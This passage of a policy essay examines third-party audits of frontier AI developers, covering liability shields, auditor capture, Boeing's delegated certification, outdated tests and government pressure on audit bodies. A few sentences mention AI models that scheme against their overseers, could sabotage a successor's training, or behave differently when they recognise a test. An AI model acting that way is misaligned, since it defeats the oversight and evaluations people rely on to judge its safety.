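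Leicht also thinks that developers who expect AI to transform the world may not worry much about being sued. If he is right, lawsuits would do little to restrain them, but protection from lawsuits would do little to persuade them to be audited.

A safe harbour would also weaken insurance as a check on developers. According to AI Frontiers, insurers can require safety fixes as a condition of further cover, but they have less reason to do so if nobody can sue the developer successfully. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which can show regulators what went wrong.

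Under a strong legal shield, injured people can lose their claims even after a product has proved faulty, as happened with a medical device. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator wire because some of the wires had fractured inside patients. The next year, in a case about another device, the Supreme Court ruled that full federal approval before sale blocks most state-law claims over a device's safety. Courts then dismissed many lawsuits from patients with the wires. These dismissals don't show that the shield made Medtronic careless, since the company had designed the wires before the ruling.

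A limited safe harbour is easier to defend than a complete one. It could cover only the harms that the auditor examined, end if the developer hid something from the auditor, and come with a fund for victims. The presumption of reasonable care in the Ohio bill is also safer than a complete safe harbour, because the injured person can still try to prove negligence. Regulators could check for weaker incentives by looking at what a developer does after it is certified. If it cuts precautions that the auditor's standard doesn't mention, the certificate has probably weakened its incentive to take care.

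### When officials forget how to do the work

A government that leaves audits to others may lose the ability to tell good audits from bad ones. Leicht expects officials to have less and less reason to understand the details of AI or stay in close contact with experts. Limited access to computing power makes this worse. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold labs accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

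Confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors may keep officials from seeing audit findings, so that only the auditors learn from each inspection. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these agreements should never stop a regulator from reading the results.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator delegating work and losing track of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had for decades allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to do some certification work on its behalf. Flying became extremely safe during those decades, so delegation doesn't always fail. It also saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

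By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the FAA, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The new aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS could originally move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act on a single sensor's reading. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers did not. In 2016 Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who didn't know about the change agreed.

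Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS again and again on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Congressional investigators found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result and didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of employees in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

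Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it in several ways.

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
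- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf.
- Managers who interfere with these employees can face fines.
- The FAA received authority to spend more on engineers and other technical staff.

Even after these changes, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out its bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but accident investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory.

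Boeing's delegates worked for Boeing, so they resembled an internal audit team more than an outside audit body. An assigned AI auditor would be much more independent. But the FAA also had too few people of its own who understood how the parts of the aircraft worked together, and more independent delegates would not have fixed that. An AI regulator could face the same problem if separate bodies covered biology, cybersecurity and safeguards.

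A government can keep its oversight from weakening by doing some of the testing itself, including repeating a sample of the auditors' work. A legislature can then ask officials why they accepted a recent audit. If they can only repeat the auditor's conclusion, the government has delegated its judgement as well as the audit work.

### When auditors and developers share a labour market

Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so audit bodies recruit from the companies they check and lose people to them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, as did Miles Brundage before he founded AVERI. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join the UK's AI Security Institute. None of these moves suggests wrongdoing, and without people who make them there would be hardly any skilled outsiders.

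Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that conflict-of-interest rules may not catch an auditor who hopes for a job at the company she is checking. He examined the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum and found that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, the company offers an evaluator a job at four times the evaluator's salary during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman concludes that such evaluations are clearly captured, but a loophole that lets someone hide a conflict doesn't show that a conflict has changed a finding.

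There is better evidence from credit rating agencies, whose analysts often take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. But a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to advertise their skill. An AI auditor might also impress a future employer by finding a difficult fault, but she would have more reason to go easy if the fault would delay that employer's product.

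Embedded assessors can also become too friendly with the staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating some of the auditors would help more than keeping them away from the staff.

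People who trained together may also overlook the same things. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault. If they work independently in every sense, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8 percent. If they learned the same methods and always miss the same faults, it is still 20 percent. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This is a good idea, but it will work much better if some of the assessors come from other fields, such as accident investigation or military security. Licensing could make such variety harder to achieve. NTIA notes that professional credentials can shut out capable people if too few bodies control them.

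A public register would show how often assessors move between audit bodies and the developers they audit. Each audit body could publish how many of its lead assessors had worked for the audited developer in the previous two years, and how many joined the developer within a year of the audit.

### When the tests grow old

The professions that audit other industries took decades to develop, usually in response to failures and crises, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Frontier AI may change several times before auditors agree on how to test the current generation. Evaluation methods are also still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it remains to build an evaluation that measures what the assessor intends, despite guidelines from universities, companies and governments.

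Outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, and this method is already outdated. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, as they would have for the Hugging Face attack, and that a dangerous model could sabotage the training of its successor inside the company. Apollo benefits from this argument because it sells embedded evaluation, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

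Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result can overstate how safe they are in ordinary use.

Outdated methods are a problem for government testers and written rules too, but an audit body has an added reason to keep them. It may have spent years building a test, training staff to run it and persuading customers to trust the result. Replacing the test is expensive and makes earlier certificates look weaker. Under the FRONTIER Act, a body with obsolete methods could lose its licence, which would help if officials knew enough to recognise an obsolete method.

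A test is probably out of date if every new model passes it and nobody learns anything from the results. Auditors should publish the date they last revised each test, and name a recent model that failed it or a planted fault that it caught. They should also let a certificate expire when the test behind it goes out of date. An auditor with no valid test for a risk would then have to write "not examined", which is much safer than giving a confident answer based on an old method.

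### When audits displace other protections

Developers and politicians can offer audits in place of other rules. The White House Accord promised outside auditors, and NPR reported that it signalled no government regulation for now. CNBC reported that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Offering audits instead of rules appeals to a government that dislikes regulation, because it sounds like oversight and needs no new law.

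Reliance on audit bodies can weaken oversight even when the audits themselves are useful. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can also use evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques to influence the law. A regulator who sees a respectable private test may decide that she doesn't need a rule. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would make this trade more openly by overriding some state laws in exchange for federal audits.

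Audits can also narrow attention to the risks that developers prefer to discuss. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, warns that a badly built system of assessors could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York City's hiring audits as an example. Broadband Breakfast reports that the paper also warns about capture and finds that industry proposals focus mostly on catastrophic risk, a focus that may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties.

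Suppose a state has one small office for AI. If a new law makes that office supervise audits of biological risk at ten developers, its staff may have no time left to deal with a landlord's software that wrongly rejects tenants. This could happen without anyone deciding that the tenants don't matter, because the office would have deadlines only for the audits.

A focus on catastrophe is still reasonable in a law about frontier models. A pandemic could kill far more people than faulty tenant-screening software, and other agencies already enforce laws against discrimination. An audit that tried to cover every harm might examine all of them badly. The focus becomes a problem when legislators use the audit as a reason to repeal or stop enforcing the laws that cover other harms.

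The Center for Democracy and Technology paper also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Audit requirements can have this effect even if they apply equally to everyone. A company that has worked with assessors for years will have the right records and staff, while a newcomer may have to wait for an available auditor. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, compares this to bridge inspection in a country with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait, where the shortage has the same effect as a ban.

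The figures are invented, and the newsletter acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would not make start-ups hire licensed assessors. The barrier to competition would mainly affect a company about to challenge the leaders. Legislators could reduce the damage by letting a company continue its existing work while it waits for an auditor, as long as it does not release a model with new dangerous abilities.

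Replacing audit bodies with a government agency would not remove these risks, because an agency could also neglect civil rights or favour established companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI companies interfere with regulation and describes governments as complicit. The choice between audit bodies and an agency matters less than whether the other protections remain in force while the auditors learn their job.

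A useful way to check any new proposal is to compare it with Bogen's list of what should accompany outside assessment, which includes standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, she told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". If a bill repeals existing protections on the day it passes but leaves the duty to fix faults for later, the public loses those protections in exchange for an audit that may not lead to any changes.

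## Can audit bodies pursue aims that regulators dislike?

Audit bodies have aims of their own, which will sometimes differ from those of the government in power. For example, an audit body might publicly object to a bill, and the officials who license the body might resent the objection.

### Where the aims come from

An audit body's aims can differ from a regulator's. Many people who turn down far higher pay at an AI company to audit one do so because they believe AI could cause a disaster, and donors who share that belief pay their salaries. The body also needs a reputation among researchers and customers, which it won't earn by repeating what officials already say. An accounting firm that audits AI developers would care more about keeping clients and avoiding lawsuits, but those aims can also differ from a regulator's.

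AVERI wants more and better auditing. Its donors, listed in Brundage's launch announcement, include Coefficient Giving (a large funder, formerly Open Philanthropy), Fathom, the insurer AI Underwriting Company, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Its advisers include Dean Ball and Gillian Hadfield, who have each designed a system of private oversight.

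Brundage argues that people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone can still agree on audits, since electricity and the internet also gave rise to industries that manage their risks. But he takes a side in the dispute over requiring government approval before deployment. He thinks it "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI", which would put him at odds with a regulator that wanted this power.

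METR says its purpose is to develop scientific ways to assess catastrophic risks from AI, so that people can make good decisions about AI. Most of its funding comes from donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Apollo started in 2023 with charitable grants and also sells evaluations, so it depends more on developers' goodwill than METR does.

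These ties show which risks each group is likely to look for first and which laws it is likely to support, but they don't show that any finding was wrong.

### Four kinds of conflict

An audit body can be **stricter than the law**. In the earlier biological weapons example, the law might require the developer to test whether its model helps beginners make a weapon, while the audit body refuses to give a favourable opinion until the developer also tests the model with trained biologists. A developer that hired the body voluntarily can ignore the demand or find another auditor. But if the developer can't operate without the body's approval, the body has in effect changed the law, and the regulator has good reason to object.

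An audit body may also study risks that regulators don't focus on. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 focused on cyberattacks, while Apollo mostly studies scheming. This difference is useful because someone outside the government is examining a risk that officials might neglect. It becomes a problem if an auditor uses a legally required audit to study the risk that interests her most and does the required work badly.

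Conflicts over **publishing what officials want kept quiet** are harder to settle. An auditor who finds that a model helps hackers attack hospitals may want to warn patients, while officials want to wait until the hospitals have fixed their software. The officials may be right, but secrecy can also hide their own mistakes. Security researchers have found that deadlines are a workable compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An AI law could set a similar deadline and require officials to give a judge their reasons for any extension.

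Finally, an audit body can be more lenient than officials want. Suppose an auditor had judged Anthropic's Fable 5 safe to release in June 2026, just before the Commerce Department restricted it. She might have had better evidence than the department, or grown too close to the company. Elected governments should decide how much danger the public must accept, so the restriction should normally stand during an appeal. But the auditor should be free to publish her reasons for disagreeing.

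Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if auditors reported evidence and governments decided how to respond. An auditor might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a deadly attack within a year. A minister may accept that risk, but should not be able to make the auditor write 1 in 100,000. In practice the two roles overlap somewhat, because auditors choose what to measure and how cautious to be when the evidence is limited.

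### How governments have treated checkers they disliked

In August 2011 Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three large credit rating agencies, lowered its rating of US government debt from AAA to AA+. The Treasury complained that S&P had made a $2 trillion error. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion, accusing it of knowingly inflating its ratings of mortgage investments before the financial crisis. It did not sue Moody's or Fitch, which had also rated many of these investments too highly but had kept the United States at AAA.

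S&P said the lawsuit was revenge for the downgrade. The chairman of its parent company swore that Timothy Geithner, then the treasury secretary, had telephoned him three days after the downgrade and warned that the government would respond. Geithner denied making any threat. In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle the federal case and related state cases. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it withdrew the accusation of revenge and acknowledged that the government's documents did not support it. Moody's paid $864 million over similar claims in 2017.

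The settlement and the later case against Moody's suggest that the government had good grounds to sue. But in 2013 an outsider couldn't easily have told whether the lawsuit was justified or vindictive, because S&P had done bad work and had also embarrassed the government. S&P had enough money to fight for two years, and it didn't restore the government's AAA rating. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could run out of money long before a court examined the government's motives.

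University accreditors depend more directly on official approval. American colleges can receive federal student aid only if they are approved by an accreditor that the Education Department recognises. During his 2024 campaign, Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against universities. In April 2025 he ordered the department to hold accreditors to account for requiring diversity policies he considered unlawful, if necessary by ending their recognition. In the same order, he criticised accreditors for approving colleges with poor results and called for new ones to compete with them.

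The accreditors changed their standards quickly. The American Bar Association's accrediting council had suspended its diversity standard for law schools in February 2025, under earlier pressure, and it extended the suspension after the order. The body that accredits medical schools dropped its diversity requirement in May. Neither had lost its recognition. This shows that officials can change what a private body checks just by threatening its recognition, though people who consider the old standards discriminatory can call the change a proper correction.

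Officials can also use an oversight body against an organisation it oversees. In June 2025 the Education Department told Columbia University's accreditor that the university had broken civil rights law and no longer met the accreditor's standards. The accreditor issued Columbia a formal warning later that month. An administration in a dispute with an AI developer could put similar pressure on the developer's audit body.

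In 2025 Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June the Senate dropped the provision because its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The PCAOB survived because of this procedural rule, and apparently not because of its good record.

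Although the PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, the SEC has plenty of control over it. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given the board's members too much protection from dismissal, and the SEC can now dismiss them without proving misconduct. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman asked the PCAOB's chair to resign, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was also about 9 percent smaller than the year before. Similar changes have happened under Democrats. The SEC removed a previous PCAOB chairman in 2021, soon after President Biden took office.

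NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites and needs no licence to do so. Advertisers use its ratings to avoid unreliable sites. Some conservatives say that the ratings are biased and deprive right-wing outlets of income, which NewsGuard denies. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded many documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into advertising boycotts. The FTC also approved a merger of two big advertising groups on condition that the merged company not use certain ratings of news outlets to decide where to advertise. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions and driving away its customers.

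The dispute over NewsGuard suggests that officials who can't revoke a body's licence can still put pressure on its customers. Filing a lawsuit doesn't prove the allegations in it, and regulators are entitled to investigate boycotts that restrict competition. But in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, because she found that the agency was probably retaliating against the group for its reporting.

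These cases make government attacks on audit bodies look more common than they are, because the many private bodies that officials leave alone don't make news. UL has tested electrical products for more than a century without much political trouble. Frontier AI auditors are likely to face more trouble, because their findings will affect some of the country's most valuable companies and its rivalry with China.

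### What happened to CAISI

In April 2026 the Trump administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. It removed him after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports the official account, that the Commerce Department decided against appointing Burns before he had completed the hiring formalities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

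The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible. In late February and early March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became the center's acting director.

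The stop-work order that Dean Ball mentioned on Hyperdimensional is less certain. He wrote that it reportedly kept CAISI's staff even from talking to other government agencies. News reports confirm only that in June the national cyber director and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order (Wall Street Journal, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

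White House officials also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. But the same article says CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. CAISI may have been under a complete stop-work order earlier in the spring, but the article's reporting is inconsistent with one in June.

The administration had a security argument for ordering CAISI to stop publishing, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help attackers. But the order covered more than dangerous details. In a letter published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd pointed out that CAISI's public work had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White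 House to let CAISI publish again where possible.

CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

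### Is a private body safer from politics?

The CAISI episode is good evidence that private bodies are freer to publish than government ones. Between June and November, CAISI published nothing, while METR released reports on the Hugging Face attack and on the speed of Anthropic's research. The White House couldn't fire METR's director for having once worked at OpenAI. AI companies could redact METR's reports, so private bodies face outside pressure too, but they can at least disclose that a redaction took place.

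The episode is weaker evidence that private bodies are safe, because Anthropic is also private and the government still tried to cut it off from federal agencies and their contractors. METR also had no licence for an official to revoke. If it needed a licence to audit, its position would be closer to that of the university accreditors, who gave in without losing their recognition.

A public body can also have more protection than CAISI. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, wants to make CAISI a permanent unit by law. Congress could also require it to publish a summary of every assessment within a fixed time, with a narrow exception for details that would help attackers. A publishing requirement would probably do more good than trying to protect the director's job. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing at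 will the single head of a consumer finance agency, and it might take the same view of a powerful AI regulator.

Having both government and private audit bodies would be safer. If the government silenced its own testers, private ones could still warn the public. If donors or developers stopped supporting the private ones, the government would still have staff who understood the models.

### Who gave them the right to decide?

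The democratic objection to independent audit bodies is serious. Voters can't remove METR's donors or AVERI's board the way they can remove a government that writes bad safety rules. A few foundations fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. If insurers, customers and courts all relied on these bodies' standards, those donors' views about which risks matter could shape the rules for everyone.

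Credit ratings show how a private opinion can become public policy. For decades, American regulators used ratings in their rules, such as limits on what banks and money market funds could hold. A downgrade could therefore force an institution to sell an investment, whatever its managers thought of it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in these rules. Rating agencies could still publish their opinions, but those opinions had less legal force.

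Supporters of independent bodies reply that companies, unions and charities all try to influence policy, and that AI developers can spend far more on this than their auditors can. They also say that an auditor is useful partly because it is willing to embarrass the government. If its findings always agreed with official policy, people who distrust the government would have no reason to believe them, and officials would learn little from them.

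Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on an audit's legal consequences. An audit body can reasonably choose its own aims, as a newspaper does, if companies can ignore its reports. But if an unfavorable report stops a company from releasing its product, the public needs some control over the standard the audit applies.

American constitutional law draws a similar line. Under the private-delegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private group government power over other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry, including companies that disagreed. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised law that let industry boards only propose prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change.

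Courts still consider whether a government agency has the final say over a private body's decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerage firms, probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates much of what is owed, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

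The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe under this doctrine, since a licensed auditor can only report a danger, and the commerce secretary decides whether to stop the developer. A law that automatically banned any model that failed a private audit would be much easier to challenge. Ball's 2025 plan falls between the two, because private bodies would make the final decision on many standards but developers could choose not to join. If certification became compulsory, as he later suggested it might, Congress would be wise to let officials review each standard.

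The more legal force an audit has, the more control officials must have over the auditor, and they can use that control to protect themselves. Giving officials a say over standards and penalties, but not over what the auditor reports, would resolve much of the legal concern without letting them edit the findings.

### How a licence can punish an unwelcome finding

A government has to be able to remove bad auditors, but it can also use that power to threaten good ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists specific grounds for revoking an auditor's licence. This is much better than leaving the decision to an official's discretion, but an official could still misuse several of those grounds.

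| Ground | Proper use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor's methods are obsolete** | She still relies on a test that every new model passes | An official calls a test outdated after it finds a fault in a favoured company's model |
| **The auditor has lost her independence from the industry** | A lead assessor buys shares in the developer | An official objects to past jobs at AI companies, but only at the body he dislikes |
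| **A model she approved did not keep risk acceptable** | The model helps criminals carry out an attack that she should have foreseen | No harm occurs, but a new official considers the risk too high |
| **The auditor's plan was misleading** | She claimed to employ biologists who did not exist | An official treats a small error about staffing as a serious deception |

The independence ground is especially easy to misuse because so many qualified auditors have worked for a developer. If the Washington Post's account of Burns's dismissal is right, officials have already used a past job at Anthropic as a reason to remove someone.

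The bill would give auditors some protection by requiring the Under Secretary for AI Security to publish draft licensing rules and accept public comments before the rules took effect. But the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the expert panels could only advise on revocations. The grounds for revocation also protect an auditor's independence from the AI industry but don't mention independence from the government.

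An older case shows how much a licence can depend on who is in office. In December 2016 the Obama administration ended its recognition of ACICS, an accreditor that had approved two large chains of for-profit colleges before they collapsed. In March 2018 a judge sent the decision back because officials had not considered relevant evidence, and the Trump administration restored recognition that year. The Biden administration ended it again in 2022. ACICS had serious faults, so at least one of the revocations was probably deserved, but students and colleges had to keep up with a decision that changed with each president.

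### Which safeguards would help?

Court review is the most important safeguard against a vindictive revocation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally tell a licence holder in writing what it did wrong and give it a chance to fix the problem before starting to revoke the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was deliberate, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An AI regulator would be tempted to use the safety exception every time, so Congress should define it narrowly for auditors.

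A judge can also assess the government's reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record that the government had to submit for its action against Anthropic as "slim". But Anthropic could pay for a long case while it continued to earn billions of dollars. ACICS waited fifteen months for its ruling, and a small audit body with no clients might not last that long. Such a body should be able to keep its licence during an appeal unless officials convince a judge that its work is putting people in immediate danger.

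Regulators would find it harder to silence **several audit bodies** than one. If three groups with different donors examine the same model and all find the same fault, an official can't easily dismiss the finding as one group's politics. This safeguard works best when a public body assigns the work, so that auditors don't compete for clients by being lenient. Licences from more than one government would also help. A body that lost its federal licence could keep working under a Californian or European one, although a federal law that overrides state audit duties might leave it little to do in California.

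Published methods protect the auditor and the government from each other. An auditor might announce before a test that she will report a serious fault if more than 5 percent of attempts succeed. If 8 percent succeed, officials can't claim that she invented the standard to embarrass them, and she can't quietly raise the limit to 10 percent to please them. She should still keep the test questions private so that developers don't train their models on the answers.

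Varied funding helps only if the funders have different priorities. AVERI could lose its largest donor and keep more than half its money, so it has some protection from one angry funder. But ten foundations that all worry mainly about catastrophic AI risk may be no more likely than one to pay for work on other harms. A public fund that developers have to pay into would add a different source, as long as officials couldn't withhold money after an unwelcome report.

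**Legal protection for speech** matters most to audit bodies without a licence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone for their views. The National Rifle Association had accused a New York regulator of pushing insurers and banks to stop working with the group. By the same reasoning, an official couldn't lawfully pressure AI developers to drop METR because she disliked its opinions. To win such a case, METR would have to prove that she had done so.

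The First Amendment protects an auditor less if she learned something under a confidentiality agreement or if her licence limits what she may publish. The licence should therefore state that she may publish her conclusion, with only dangerous details and genuine trade secrets removed. If officials move to revoke her licence within a year of a report they opposed, the law could also make them prove that they would have done so without the report.
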